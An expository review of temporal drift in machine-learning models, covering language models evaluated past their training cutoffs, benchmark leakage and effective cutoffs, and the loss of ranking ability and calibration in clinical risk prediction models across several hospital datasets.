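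Röttger and Pierrehumbert cite earlier studies in which hate-speech detectors performed worse the later the posts were written, though most research of that kind had not used pretrained models. Koh and colleagues point out that what people regard as toxic today may not have appeared in data from a few months ago. Their toxicity benchmark cannot measure this, because it divides comments into training and test sets by randomly assigning articles, regardless of date.

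A moderation decision can also remove a class. In June 2020, four months after the Reddit data end, Reddit closed two of the five political forums for hosting content that promoted hate and violence. A forum classifier still in use then would have kept predicting two labels that no longer occurred.

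## Language models tested past their training cutoff

Researchers can test a language model for decay without labelled data by measuring its perplexity on dated text. *Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021) used perplexity to track models month by month for two years past their cutoffs. Those models are tiny by current standards, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

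### Perplexity month by month

For each of three text collections, Lazaridou and colleagues trained two models of 287 million parameters on equal amounts of text. The outdated model's training text ended in September 2017, while the control's ran to the end of 2019. They tested both models on the same 24,000 held-out documents, 1,000 from each month of 2018 and 2019.

| Text | Perplexity, control | Perplexity, outdated model | Increase | Share of control's text from 2018–2019 |
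|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, 2007–2019 | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| News, 1969–2019 | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0% | 34.8% |
| arXiv abstracts, 1986–2019 | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9% | 14.5% |

The increase is largest where the control had the most recent text, so the three percentages depend on how up to date each control was. They don't show that one kind of text ages faster than another.

Perplexity also varies from month to month with the length of the documents, so Lazaridou and colleagues tracked the outdated model's perplexity relative to the control's. This relative perplexity rose over the two years on all three collections. They also trained eleven models on equally large news collections that ended at six-month intervals, going back to September 2012. The earlier the training text ended, the worse the model predicted the news of 2018 and 2019.

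The outdated model's predictions worsened fastest on proper nouns and numbers. It did poorly on people in the news whose positions had changed, such as Bolsonaro and Pompeo, and its predictions worsened faster on politics and sport than on lifestyle topics. Predictions of common nouns worsened less per word, but common nouns are so frequent that they accounted for most of the overall increase in error.

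Lazaridou and colleagues also identified 287 words, such as "Novichok", that were common in the test period but absent or much rarer in the training text. The outdated model's perplexity was 110 on these words and 22 on all words. Only part of that difference comes from the model's age, because unusual names are hard for any model to predict. They don't report the control model's perplexity on these words, which would help show how large that part is.

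Increasing the model's size by 60%, to 448 million parameters, lowered perplexity by 5.5% but did not significantly change how fast perplexity rose over time. By late 2019, the smaller control predicted the news better than the larger outdated model. This increase in size is too small to show what happens in models hundreds of times larger.

### Recent fine-tuning and an old pretraining date

In an experiment with four pretrained models, Longpre and colleagues found that fine-tuning on recent examples, which is cheaper than pretraining again, did not make up for a model's age. The table shows the points lost for each year of mismatch in their 1.5-billion-parameter models.

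| Task | Old fine-tuning data | Old pretraining data |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher of a news article | 5.63 | 0.59 |
| Party of a politician, from a tweet | 4.93 | 0.28 |
| Summary of a news article | 2.91 | 0.73 |
| Type of a name in a tweet | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Conference of an AI paper | 0.24 | 0.23 |

On average, the fine-tuning date matters about seven times as much as the pretraining date, but the ratio varies greatly between tasks. For the publisher task, a team with a limited budget would clearly do better to spend it on new labels. For the conference task, a year of mismatch reduces performance about as much in pretraining as in fine-tuning. The fine-tuning losses on that task follow a straight line only loosely (correlation 0.36), so the two effects may not be exactly equal.

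The reverse remedy, a recently pretrained model with old labels, does no better. *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models* (2024) compares models on social-media tasks, some with pretraining text that reached the test period and some without. If recent pretraining made up for old labels, the first group would gain less from new labels. The average relative gains were 2.0% for the first group and 0.6% for the second in classifying topics, 3.5% and 3.8% in recognising names, and 2.1% and 1.9% in working out whom a name refers to. The groups contain different models, so small differences between them mean little, but the results show no sign that recent pretraining makes up for old labels.

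Longpre and colleagues found that language models lost accuracy when the test data were either older or newer than the pretraining data. Models pretrained on web text up to 2022 did worse on tests from the Obama years than older models did. The loss was steeper when the test data were newer, as happens with every deployed model.

### Excess loss

The four models in that comparison are spaced at least three years apart, which is too coarse to show the shape of the decline. Thomas and colleagues provide the most detailed current evidence. They pretrained a separate 411-million-parameter model on each year of three web collections: FineWeb-Edu (2013–2025), DCLM-Baseline (2013–2022) and Nemotron-CC (2013–2024). Every model trained on 8.2 billion tokens, so no year had more training data than another.

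Write L(s, t) for the loss on text from year t of the model pretrained on year s. The excess loss is

ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

The second term is the aligned model's loss, and subtracting it corrects for the difficulty of the test year, as Luu and colleagues did for task scores. If the 2015 model has a loss of 3.10 on text from 2020 and the 2020 model has a loss of 3.02, the excess loss is 0.08. Because loss is the logarithm of perplexity, the older model's perplexity is about 8% higher (e^0.08 ≈ 1.083).

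In all three collections, the excess loss grew smoothly with the time gap and was larger for an older model on newer text than for a newer model on older text. One likely reason is that a crawl from 2020 still contains many pages written in 2015.

This design trains the aligned model only on text from the test year, which avoids a weakness of the earlier experiment, where the control for the smaller news collection drew just 6% of its text from the test period. The drawback of training on single years is that a model trained on all the text up to its cutoff would have trained on more of the material that persists from year to year, and its losses might grow at a different rate.

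The dates are crawl dates, so the excess loss probably understates the decay on newly written text. It is also averaged over all tokens, most of which are ordinary words, so a small average could hide a large loss on the few names and numbers that a user asks about.

### Fixed models whose scores rise

Existing language models usually can't be compared with a version trained on data from the test period, and their raw scores can rise or fall on later data. Thomas and colleagues tested two GPT-5.6 models, which did worse on later citations but better on later news.

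In the citation test, a model reads a paragraph with its citations removed, along with the titles and abstracts of all the papers cited in the article, and must decide which paper belongs in each gap. The test uses 5,000 articles from each year between 2012 and 2025. The news test has 16,307 questions about articles from 2007 to 2020, and the model must answer from memory. The models had no web access, and Thomas and colleagues turned off extended reasoning.

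Scores fell on the task that supplies the relevant text rather than on the task that relies on memory, which suggests that missing facts were not the main influence. The fall may come from the design of the citation test, which offers as many candidates as there are papers cited in the article. If later articles have longer reference lists, the model must choose from more candidates and is more likely to make a mistake. Scores on news may have improved because the web holds more text about the events of 2019 than about those of 2007. Thomas and colleagues did not test either explanation.

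Neither trend is evidence of decay past a cutoff. The news questions stop in 2020. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) gives December 2025 as the documented cutoff of the earlier GPT-5.5, so unless GPT-5.6 has an older cutoff, all the citation articles also fall within its training period. Two versions of Gemma 3, an open Google model, did much better at telling real from fake Reddit posts as the posts' dates moved from 2012 to 2019, but those dates also precede the model's cutoff of August 2024. A trend in a fixed model's scores shows how the test changed over time. It can be attributed to the model's age only if the trend bends at the cutoff or a newer model does not share it.

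Thomas and colleagues use such trends to forecast a model's future scores, which does not require knowing their cause.

### Subjects that age at different speeds

In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from 114 Common Crawl releases dated May 2013 to July 2024. They trained models on one release after another and tested them on dated text about particular subjects, including accepted Stack Exchange answers and the manuals for successive versions of two programming libraries.

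Li and colleagues found that mixing old web crawls back into the training data made models worse at predicting answers on Stack Overflow, a site for programmers, and the manual of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. It improved predictions for mathematics and for NumPy, an older library for numerical work. They conclude that Stack Overflow and PyTorch change quickly, while mathematics and NumPy are more stable.

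That conclusion is plausible, since software instructions go out of date much more often than mathematical answers. But old crawls would also help with mathematics if they contained more of it, whether or not the subject had changed. A more direct test would compare the excess loss on each subject at an equal time gap.

Even within programming, a model's accuracy can decay at different rates for different libraries. A team whose assistant answers questions about both NumPy and PyTorch should score them separately, because good results on NumPy could hide a growing number of outdated answers about PyTorch.

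### Models with a dated checkpoint for every year

Researchers in economics also train models with strict cutoffs. To test whether news could have predicted share prices in 2015, for example, they need a model trained on nothing written later. For *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026), Kelly, Schwab and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of web text in date order, saving a copy when the text reached the end of each year from 2013 to 2024.

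Comparing these copies does not cleanly measure decay, because they are stages of a single training run. The 2024 copy was trained on everything the 2017 copy was, plus seven more years of text. If it does better on a question, the cause may be newer text or simply more training.

The distinction matters for *What Improves During Pretraining?* by Su, Wu and colleagues (2026), who describe the copies as models trained on separate yearly portions of the web. They used the eight copies from 2017 to 2024 to find out which of 16,239 benchmark questions depend on the training year. For each question with its correct answer, they computed the average negative log-likelihood per token under each copy. Their temporal variability score is the standard deviation of those eight values divided by their mean.

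Late in training, six other language models improved faster on the questions with high variability. At the end of training, they scored an average of 7.3 points higher on these questions, after adjusting for guessing. Su and colleagues interpret variability as a sign that some knowledge appears less consistently in web text from different years.

If the copies are successive stages of one run, a simpler explanation is that models learn some questions late in training. Such a question will become more likely from one copy to the next, and so will have a high variability score. Other models would probably learn it late too. The example questions fit this explanation, since the highly variable ones include what turns a meteoroid into a meteorite and how to tell when baked goods are done, and neither answer has changed since 2017.

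The separate, equally trained models of Thomas and colleagues are therefore better evidence about the effect of a training year than the yearly copies, which are better suited to their original purpose of keeping future information out.

### Missing facts and changed language

A language model may score lower on data from after its training cutoff because it lacks new facts or because the way people write has changed. Lazaridou and colleagues ran two question-answering tests that help separate these causes.

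In one test, models pretrained on news up to each year from 2012 to 2019 answered 438 questions from memory about who held a government post in 2019. Accuracy was substantially lower for models whose training text ended earlier. In a second test, models were given a news article with each of 10,000 questions from 2009. A model trained on text up to the end of 2008 and one trained on text up to the end of 2009 both reached an F1 of 0.47.

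The contrast suggests that missing facts caused most of the loss in the first test. It doesn't show that changes in language are harmless, because the time gap in the second test was only a year and the model could copy its answer from the article. A model might still lose accuracy over time on a task that depends on how people express an attitude, like identifying political forums, even when given the full text.

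There is good evidence that the language of the web changes in ways unrelated to particular facts. In the three collections that Thomas and colleagues studied, documents grew longer, and the mix of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech moved further from the 2013 mix almost every year. The average pages of the first and last years differed about as much as two of the collections differed from each other in 2013. Some of the recent change probably comes from machine-written text. The share of text that a detector classed as AI-generated was flat until the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and then rose sharply.

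A tester can check whether an outdated model does worse only because it lacks a fact by adding that fact to the prompt. If the model then does as well as a newer one, the missing fact was the only cause. If it still does worse, the wording or the task itself has probably changed.

### Leaked test items

A model's score can also drop at its training cutoff because its scores on earlier questions overstate its ability. Suppose a benchmark's questions and answers are on the web and a model's training text ends in June 2025. The model may have read the answers to questions published before then, but not to those published later. If so, it will score lower on the later questions even if it can work out the answers to both equally well.

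A simple before-and-after comparison can mistake decay for leakage as easily as leakage for decay. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models on yes-or-no forecasting questions that were settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have seen the outcomes in training. Relative to a human crowd's forecasts, four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier half of their questions than on the later half, a pattern that auditors usually take as a sign of leakage.

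Zhang and Stadie attribute the pattern to models knowing more about the months near their cutoffs than about later ones. If they are right, the pattern reflects real decay in recent models. However, the gaps shrank sharply when all five models answered questions from the same period, so differences in the questions may also have contributed.

#### Why the scores alone cannot settle it

Zhang and Stadie use the Brier loss, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. For questions settled before the cutoff,

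observed loss = honest loss − reduction from leakage

where the honest loss is what the model would have incurred without having read the outcomes. Only the left side is observable. If the observed loss is 0.15, the honest loss could be anything from 0.15 to 1, so leakage could account for any reduction from 0 to 0.85. More questions make the 0.15 more precise but do not narrow that range. For the same reason, flat scores across the cutoff do not prove that a benchmark is clean, because a leak can hide an opposite trend in difficulty.

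Even a partial memory of an event's outcome can distort a model's score. Suppose a model with no such memory would give a probability of 0.6 to an event that did happen, for a squared-error loss of 0.16. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 0.8, the loss falls by three-quarters, to 0.04.

#### Looking for a jump at the cutoff

Testers cannot separate leakage from decay using scores alone, so they need other information, such as the model's cutoff date. Without leakage, accuracy should change gradually from month to month, but leakage stops when the training text ends. A sudden drop in accuracy between questions settled shortly before the cutoff and those settled shortly after it therefore suggests leakage. Comparing the model with others that have different cutoffs helps to rule out a sudden change in the questions as the cause.

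Zhang and Stadie checked this method by creating a leak. They trained two copies of an open model on the same 95 million tokens, including news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions, except that only one copy's documents stated the outcomes. With 64 such documents per question, the copy given the outcomes had a loss 0.063 lower than the other's. With none, there was no difference. Among the questions with 64 documents, this reduction was about thirteen times as large on the hardest fifth as on the easiest fifth.

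The method found a jump of 0.052 at the artificial cutoff in the copy with the leak, about twice the true average gain of 0.024. Most of the leaked outcomes were "no", so the copy had also learned to lean towards "no", which made its forecasts worse after the cutoff. A jump can therefore reveal a leak but overstate how much the leak raised the earlier scores.

The clearest cases on real benchmarks are in programming. LiveCodeBench collects contest problems with known release dates. Relative to models with later cutoffs, GPT-4o's share of solved problems dropped by 9.0 percentage points at its cutoff in October 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's dropped by 9.5 points at its cutoff in April 2024. Neither model showed a significant sudden change at the other dates tested. Ordinary ageing would not produce a sudden drop at a different date for each model.

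The evidence on newer models is mixed. On forecasting questions, Zhang and Stadie found a jump of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's cutoff when they compared the model with two related models' real-time forecasts. When they compared it with models from other companies, the jump was only 0.034 and not significant. They found no significant jump at the cutoffs of GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.1 or Kimi-K2.6, but the smallest effects these tests could reliably detect ranged from 0.05 to 0.11. Some of these tests could have missed a leak as strong as the largest one Zhang and Stadie planted.

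#### Rewording the questions

Another check is to change a question's wording but keep its answer. In *Test of Time*, Zhang and colleagues had a language model rephrase LiveCodeBench problems and questions based on Wikipedia, and accuracy no longer dropped after the cutoff. If the later questions had been harder, they should have remained harder after rewording, so familiar wording probably caused the original drop by raising accuracy on the earlier questions. Rephrasing may not remove all leakage, since a model can reproduce a memorised solution even when the question's wording is new.

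Su and colleagues used the release dates of their benchmarks to check for leakage. Copies of a benchmark can spread across the web only after its release, so if a model is trained on those copies, the probability it assigns to the correct answers should rise after that date. They found no such rise. They also searched 55 billion tokens of the training collection for runs of 13 tokens shared with the benchmark questions, and found matches for only 2% to 3% of the questions in the groups they compared. Most matches came from the web pages on which the questions were based. These results make widespread leakage unlikely, but the search covered only a small sample of the training text.

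### Stated and effective cutoffs

All of these tests depend on when the model's knowledge ends, and the cutoff date that a developer publishes can be a poor guide to this. Cheng and colleagues define a model's effective cutoff for a source as the date of the version of that source that the model predicts best.

For models trained on the Pile, an open collection of text, the effective cutoff for Wikipedia matched the stated one. The Pile includes a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia, which its makers counted three times, and the models predicted that month's versions of the articles best. In the RedPajama models' training data, by contrast, older copies of the articles from web crawls outweighed the full copy from March 2023.

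A model can have an effective cutoff for a source even if the source's own site was left out of the training data. RefinedWeb, another web collection, excludes Wikipedia's site, but a model trained only on RefinedWeb still predicted Wikipedia articles from around January 2020 best, because other sites had copied them. Cheng and colleagues found similar effective cutoffs in small and large versions of the same model, so a larger model trained on the same text is no more up to date.

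News articles, unlike encyclopedia entries, stay unchanged after publication, and new ones appear every day. The tested models' perplexity on *New York Times* articles began to rise in early 2020, when the web crawls used for those models ended. A model can therefore have a recent cutoff for news and an older one for facts that people revise, such as tax rules.

In a decay test, an incorrect cutoff shifts the time gap between training and test data. If a model's stated cutoff is January 2023 but its knowledge of a subject dates from 2019, a test on text from 2024 measures a gap of about five years instead of one. The accuracy loss will then seem to happen almost immediately after the stated cutoff. An incorrect cutoff can also blur the jump caused by leakage, because reports of an event take time to accumulate on the web, and text from the last months before the cutoff may be sparse.

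Later training adds to the uncertainty about a model's cutoff. *LLMLagBench* (2025) points out that developers also train models on instructions and on people's preferences, and these data have their own dates. The release date is a firm upper limit on the cutoff for a model with downloadable weights, but it is less reliable for a model available only through a company's servers.

Agarwal and Nenkova recommend testing on data from after the pretraining period where possible, and reporting the dates of every dataset used in pretraining, fine-tuning and testing. With a closed model, a tester can leave a margin of several months on each side of the stated cutoff, then repeat the analysis with the date moved, because a conclusion that depends on one exact month is unreliable.

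### Supplying current text through search

A model with web search can read about events that its training data do not cover, so search should help most when accuracy falls because the model lacks facts. In the best case, search finds the right article. The older model was given the right article for each of the 2009 news questions, and it scored as well as the newer model.

In the experiment by Lazaridou and colleagues, the outdated model had a perplexity of 695 on new words when they first appeared in a document. At the second appearance, perplexity was 76 if the first was still within the text the model could see, and 2,719 if it was not. The model could easily copy a new word from visible text but had not learned it, so supplying text helps only while that text remains in view.

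Both results assume that the model already has the right text. In practice, it must recognise that it needs to search and then find a good source. *LLMLagBench* warns that models with search may fail to recognise that a question depends on the date if it doesn't mention one, or may retrieve incomplete results. Someone who asks for "the tax-free allowance" probably wants this year's figure, but an outdated model may answer from memory because nothing in the question suggests that it needs to search.

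A useful test would give the same model the same questions without search, with search, and with a correct source already supplied. The difference in accuracy between the last two conditions shows how much the model loses by failing to search or by finding the wrong page. Questions whose answers have changed but whose wording has not would test whether the model searches when it needs to.

Search also reintroduces leakage, because a model that can read today's web may find the outcome of an event it is supposed to forecast, even if the event came after its training cutoff. For forecasting questions, the tester must restrict the search to pages as they stood on the forecast date. Filtering by publication date is not enough, because a page published before then may since have been updated with the answer.

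## How fast clinical prediction models decay

Clinical prediction models estimate a patient's chance of an outcome such as death, sepsis or readmission. Over roughly a decade, the loss in AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, ranges from almost none for deaths among liver-transplant candidates to 0.09 for sepsis in intensive care. Predicted risks often become inaccurate sooner, even in models that still rank patients well.

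### Why ranking and calibration need separate scores

Suppose a model sorts 1,000 patients into three risk groups. In the training year, 200 of them have the outcome, and the predicted risks are exactly right. A few years later, after pure label drift, the outcome is half as common, but the model's inputs are distributed as before both among patients with the outcome and among patients without it.

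| Risk group | Predicted risk | Outcomes, training year | Outcomes, later year | Actual risk, later year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 120 of 200 | 60 of 150 | 40% |
| Medium | 20% | 60 of 300 | 30 of 300 | 10% |
| Low | 4% | 20 of 500 | 10 of 550 | 1.8% |

The AUROC is 0.825 in both years, but in the later year the model predicts 172 cases and only 100 occur. A clinic that treats everyone with a predicted risk above 15% would that year treat 300 medium-risk patients whose actual risk is 10%.

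*Perioperative risk scores* describes two checks of calibration. The first compares the average predicted risk with the overall event rate, here 17.2% against 10%. The second asks whether the predictions are too spread out, and uses a line fitted to the log-odds:

log-odds of the outcome = a + b × log-odds of the predicted risk

A perfectly calibrated model has an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1. In the example the slope stays at 1 and the intercept falls to −0.81, so multiplying every patient's odds by the same factor would recalibrate the model. A slope below 1 means high predictions are too high and low ones too low. With a slope of 0.7 and an intercept of 0, the outcome occurs in about 82% of patients with a predicted risk of 90% and about 18% of those with a predicted risk of 10%.

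A model can still rank patients well after its predicted totals have become inaccurate. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) trained a model on emergency-department visits from 2016 and 2017 to predict at triage whether a patient would need admission. Its AUROC was 0.860 on the training data and averaged 0.875 from 2018 to 2023. Over the same six years, its average daily error in the number of beds needed was 7.42, compared with 0.04 in training. The training figure understates the error to expect on new data, because fitting a model usually makes its predicted total match the actual one. A version retrained every six months averaged an AUROC of 0.893 on the same visits, which suggests that the original model's ranking had also become outdated, even though its AUROC was higher than in training.

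### Kidney injury among US veterans

Label drift of this kind seems to explain much of the best-known case of calibration drift. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built seven models to predict hospital-acquired kidney injury. They trained the models on 2003 admissions to Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals across the United States and tested them on admissions from each of the next nine years. All seven continued to rank patients well but overpredicted their risk. The overprediction grew over time in the regression models but stayed small in the random forest and the neural network.

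The growing overprediction was strongly linked to changes in how common kidney injury was. All seven models were tested on the same patients, so these changes cannot explain why some models drifted more than others. The differences between models coincided with changes in how the predictors related to the outcome (concept drift).

Davis's doctoral thesis, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (2017), found the same pattern for death within 30 days of admission. The models continued to rank patients by risk about as well, but they overpredicted more as deaths became rarer. For this outcome, a regression with a penalty on large coefficients drifted about as little as the random forest, so regression models don't always drift more than machine-learning ones.

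Models can also come to underpredict risk. *Incremental Predictive Value of Post-Baseline Surgery and the Impact of Temporal Coding* (2026) fitted a model to 155 patients with endocarditis, a heart infection, from 2008–2017. The model predicted that 27.3% of 123 patients from 2018–2026 would die within 180 days, but 34.7% did. The 95% interval for the difference is −2.4 to 18.8 percentage points, so the sample is too small to establish any drift.

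### Heart disease and stroke in England

Cardiovascular models tested on English patients lost both ranking ability and calibration over time. Li, Salimi-Khorshidi and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of risk prediction models applied to longitudinal electronic health record data*, predicted the five-year risk of heart failure, stroke and coronary heart disease from English medical records, with about a million patients for each disease. They compared seven models:

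- three established risk scores, QRISK3, Framingham and ASSIGN, refitted to these records;
- three random forests, each using the predictors of one of the scores;
- BEHRT, a transformer that reads a patient's diagnoses, drugs and tests in the order they happened.

The five years ran from a baseline date chosen at random for each patient. Li and colleagues trained the models on patients with baselines up to 2000 and tested them on patients with baselines from 2000 to 2010, one year at a time. Every model's AUROC fell as the test year moved further from 2000, and it fell more for heart failure and stroke than for coronary disease. BEHRT and the random forests lost more than the risk scores, but BEHRT still had the highest AUROC on all three diseases.

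Calibration worsened most for heart failure, the only one of the three diseases whose incidence changed substantially. Apart from blood pressure and smoking status, the predictors hardly changed in distribution. Li and colleagues infer by elimination that the relation between predictors and disease had changed, but they did not measure this concept drift directly.

Patient selection may also have affected calibration. Patients counted as free of heart failure only if they had five full years of records after the baseline, while those who developed it stayed in the study however early that happened. This rule removed about two-thirds of otherwise eligible patients and raised the apparent event rate. If more patients left the records early in some years than in others, the apparent incidence would change even if the true incidence had not. The incidence of stroke and coronary disease, measured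 in the same way, stayed steady, which suggests that this was not the main cause.

A model of five-year risk also has an unavoidable delay. Its developers can't know which patients from 2000 developed heart failure until 2005, so the first half of the measured decline comes from years before anyone could have used the model. Li and colleagues therefore ran a more realistic test with five models, whose cutoffs ran from 2000 to 2004. They tested each model on patients seen just after the five years needed to observe outcomes. AUROC varied by less than 2% across the five tests, which they take as evidence that regular updating prevents decline. The result shows that losses need not accumulate, but each model may still have lost accuracy over the gap of at least five years before its test. Updating made almost no difference to calibration.

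### One intensive-care database, three results

Three groups have tested models on MIMIC-IV, the Boston hospital database, and their results for deaths range from near stability to a collapse.

Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) used the most informative design in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*. They trained neural networks on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 and compared them with aligned models in each later three-year block. Each block had 9,000 to 10,300 patients, with one admission per patient. Four hours after admission, the models predicted four outcomes: death within a week, a stay of more than three further days, the start of invasive ventilation within a day, and sepsis within a week.

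The old sepsis model lost the most accuracy. On patients from 2017–2019, its AUROC was 0.090 lower than the aligned model's (95% interval 0.080 to 0.101). The loss was also clear when predicting long stays, but smaller for death and ventilation. To show what the sepsis result would mean on a ward, Guo and colleagues considered 100 patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, and a model that raises an alarm at a predicted risk of 10%.

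| Trained on | Tested on | Sepsis cases caught, of 11 | False alarms, among 89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 2008–2010 | 7 | 25 |
| 2008–2010 | 2017–2019 | 6 | 32 |
| 2008–2016 | 2017–2019 | 8 | 29 |
| 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | 7 | 23 |

Ageing adds one missed case and seven false alarms per 100 patients. The model trained on 2008–2016 data detects more cases than the aligned model, but only because it raises more alarms. Results at a fixed threshold depend on calibration as well as ranking, so they cannot replace AUROC as a measure of ranking.

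Guo and colleagues did not investigate why the sepsis model decayed fastest, but their patient counts suggest a possible reason. They excluded patients who already had sepsis at the time of prediction. This and the task's other exclusions removed 40% of patients in 2008–2010 and 29% in 2017–2019. Either fewer patients had sepsis on arrival or the records showed it later, and in both cases the model was making predictions for a different group of patients.

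Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023) report in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time* that the AUROC for predicting death in intensive care stayed relatively stable. The records dated each of the 53,050 patients only to a three-year block, so they used the midpoint of that block. They note that such coarse dates may smooth out real changes.

In *Wild-Time*, the AUROC for predicting death in hospital falls from 0.909 to 0.729. The scores Yao and colleagues report imply an AUROC of about 0.80 in one later time block and 0.66 in the other. Their model uses only the codes for each admission's diagnoses and treatments, and US hospitals replaced their diagnosis codes during the test period. Guo and colleagues also used laboratory results, vital signs and prescriptions, and they excluded codes from the current admission, which are not available four hours into a stay.

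The *Wild-Time* result is also imprecise, with a standard deviation of 0.09 across three seeds. If scores are normally distributed across seeds, the 95% confidence interval for the mean is about 0.51 to 0.95, which extends from near chance to above the score before the cutoff. The 18-point drop is therefore a poor estimate of how fast mortality models decay.

A larger study outside Boston, *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* (Zhao, Shu and colleagues, 2026), found slow decay. It used 107,653 complete admission records from 15 public hospitals in Hong Kong. The researchers trained a separate model on each year from 2008 to 2017 and tested all ten on patients from 2018, which gives one column of a train-test matrix. For deaths, the 2008 model had an AUROC of 0.852 and the 2017 model 0.878. The 2013 model had the highest, at 0.881, so its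 data being four years older than the 2017 model's caused no visible loss of accuracy. For length of stay, the average error was 2.72 days with the 2008 model and 2.62 with the 2017 model, a difference of about 2.4 hours. Some of these small gains may come from larger training sets, if the hospitals recorded more admissions in later years.

### Outcomes that stayed stable

MIMIC-IV was one of six data sources that Zhou and colleagues examined. At each date they trained a model on all the data so far, then tested it on every later period. AUROC stayed relatively stable for two other sources:

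- death within 180 days among 143,709 candidates for a liver transplant, from 2005 to 2017;
- 14 labels, such as pneumonia and fracture, for 376,204 chest X-rays from one hospital, from 2010 to 2018.

The least stable results came from US cancer registries. Zhou and colleagues predicted five-year survival for breast, colon and lung cancer in patients from 1975 to 2013, and several models lost much of their accuracy around 2003, when the registries dropped a set of variables describing the extent of disease. The AUROC of models predicting deaths among hospital patients with COVID-19 rose and fell during the pandemic, with older models' scores roughly following those of newly trained ones.

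"Stable" here refers only to how well the model ranked patients by risk, because the study did not measure calibration. The liver model may have overpredicted deaths for years, just as the kidney-injury models overpredicted kidney injury.

Even where calibration drifts, the effect on care may be small. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* tested models for kidney injury, sepsis and delirium in several hospitals. AUROC did not change significantly over the years, but the sepsis and delirium models showed signs of calibration drift. The drift did not affect the models' clinical usefulness, measured by weighing correct alarms against false ones at a range of thresholds.

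Complex models sometimes lose accuracy faster than simple ones. In predicting survival from colon and lung cancer, boosted trees and neural networks beat logistic regression for about four years after training and then fell behind it. For COVID-19 deaths, their lead lasted seven months. In the English study, the most complex model kept its lead for ten years, probably because it started further ahead. On random splits, the neural network's AUROC for colon cancer was 0.869, against 0.863 for logistic regression. BEHRT started at 0.954 for heart failure, against 0.895 for QRISK3, so it could lose far more accuracy before falling behind.

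### What changes in a hospital

The patient population changes over time, sometimes in ways that a summary of age and sex would miss. Among the intensive-care patients Guo and colleagues studied, the average age stayed at 63 or 64, but the share recorded as white fell from 75% to 61% between the first and last time blocks.

As treatment improves, bad outcomes become rarer, which can cause a model to overpredict them. The Department of Veterans Affairs recalibrates its hospital mortality model every year to account for changes in diagnosis, coding, medical management and outcomes (*Risk-Adjusting Mortality in the Nationwide Veterans Affairs Healthcare System*).

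Testing habits affect a model because a missing test can indicate how sick a patient is. If doctors order a blood test only when they are worried, a missing result suggests a healthier patient. Once the hospital orders the test for everyone, a missing result may only mean that the laboratory is slow. A model trained under the old habit will underestimate the risk of patients whose results are late, even though they are no healthier than other patients.

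New record systems can remove or rename inputs, as the cancer registries did. The meaning of the outcome can also change. A long stay in intensive care depends on whether another ward has a free bed, and a diagnosis of sepsis depends on the criteria in use. These changes in meaning are especially hard to detect because the tester scores the model against the changed labels.

### Decay or a change of hospital

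The Epic Sepsis Model is one of the best-known failures in clinical AI, but it is weak evidence of decay. The model comes from Epic, a supplier of hospital record systems, and many US hospitals adopted it. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, notes that external evaluations found that it ranked patients' risk poorly and was poorly calibrated in routine use. But those evaluations used data from different hospitals as well as a later period, so the patients, the tests that staff ordered and the definition of sepsis may all have differed from those in the development data from the first day of use.

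A model can lose accuracy in a new place even without a time gap. When Li and colleagues trained models in some English regions and tested them in others, BEHRT's AUROC for heart failure fell by 0.044 and QRISK3's by 0.012. Kopanitsa cites a medical imaging model for detecting pneumonia that had learned features specific to particular hospitals and performed very differently elsewhere. To attribute a loss to time, a tester needs scores from the original hospital at the later date. Scores from the new hospital at the earlier date would show how much accuracy the model lost from the move alone.

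The same problem affects APACHE IV, a severity score that Hong Kong's hospitals have used since 2007. Zhao and colleagues found that it ranked patients well, with an AUROC of 0.875, but overestimated deaths. This may be because the score is old, because it was developed elsewhere, or both.

### Models in live use

Most of these studies test models on old records. Kopanitsa followed four systems in routine use at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, while nobody changed the models or their thresholds. In the table, arrows connect the results from validation before launch, the first six months of use, and the period after that, in that order.

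| System | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on hospital wards | 0.82 → 0.81 → 0.78 | 1.01 → 0.88 → 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 → 0.79 → 0.75 | 0.99 → 0.86 → 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 → 0.83 → 0.82 | 1.02 → 0.93 → 0.85 |
| Outcome risk from CT and MR scans | 0.86 → 0.83 → 0.79 | 1.03 → 0.95 → 0.89 |

For the first two systems, AUROC barely moved in the first six months while the calibration slope fell by 0.13, so a team watching only AUROC would have noticed the problem late. By the final period, the deterioration model also had an intercept of −0.36. If the slope and intercept come from the same fit, patients given a 90% risk had an actual risk of about 77%, and those given 50% had about 41%. The imaging system, by contrast, had the largest loss of AUROC and the smallest change in slope.

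The imaging result also contrasts with the stable chest X-ray scores in the archive. The live system depended on measurements that software extracted from each scan, and more of these were missing over time. Researchers using an archive usually have complete images and a fixed procedure for processing them.

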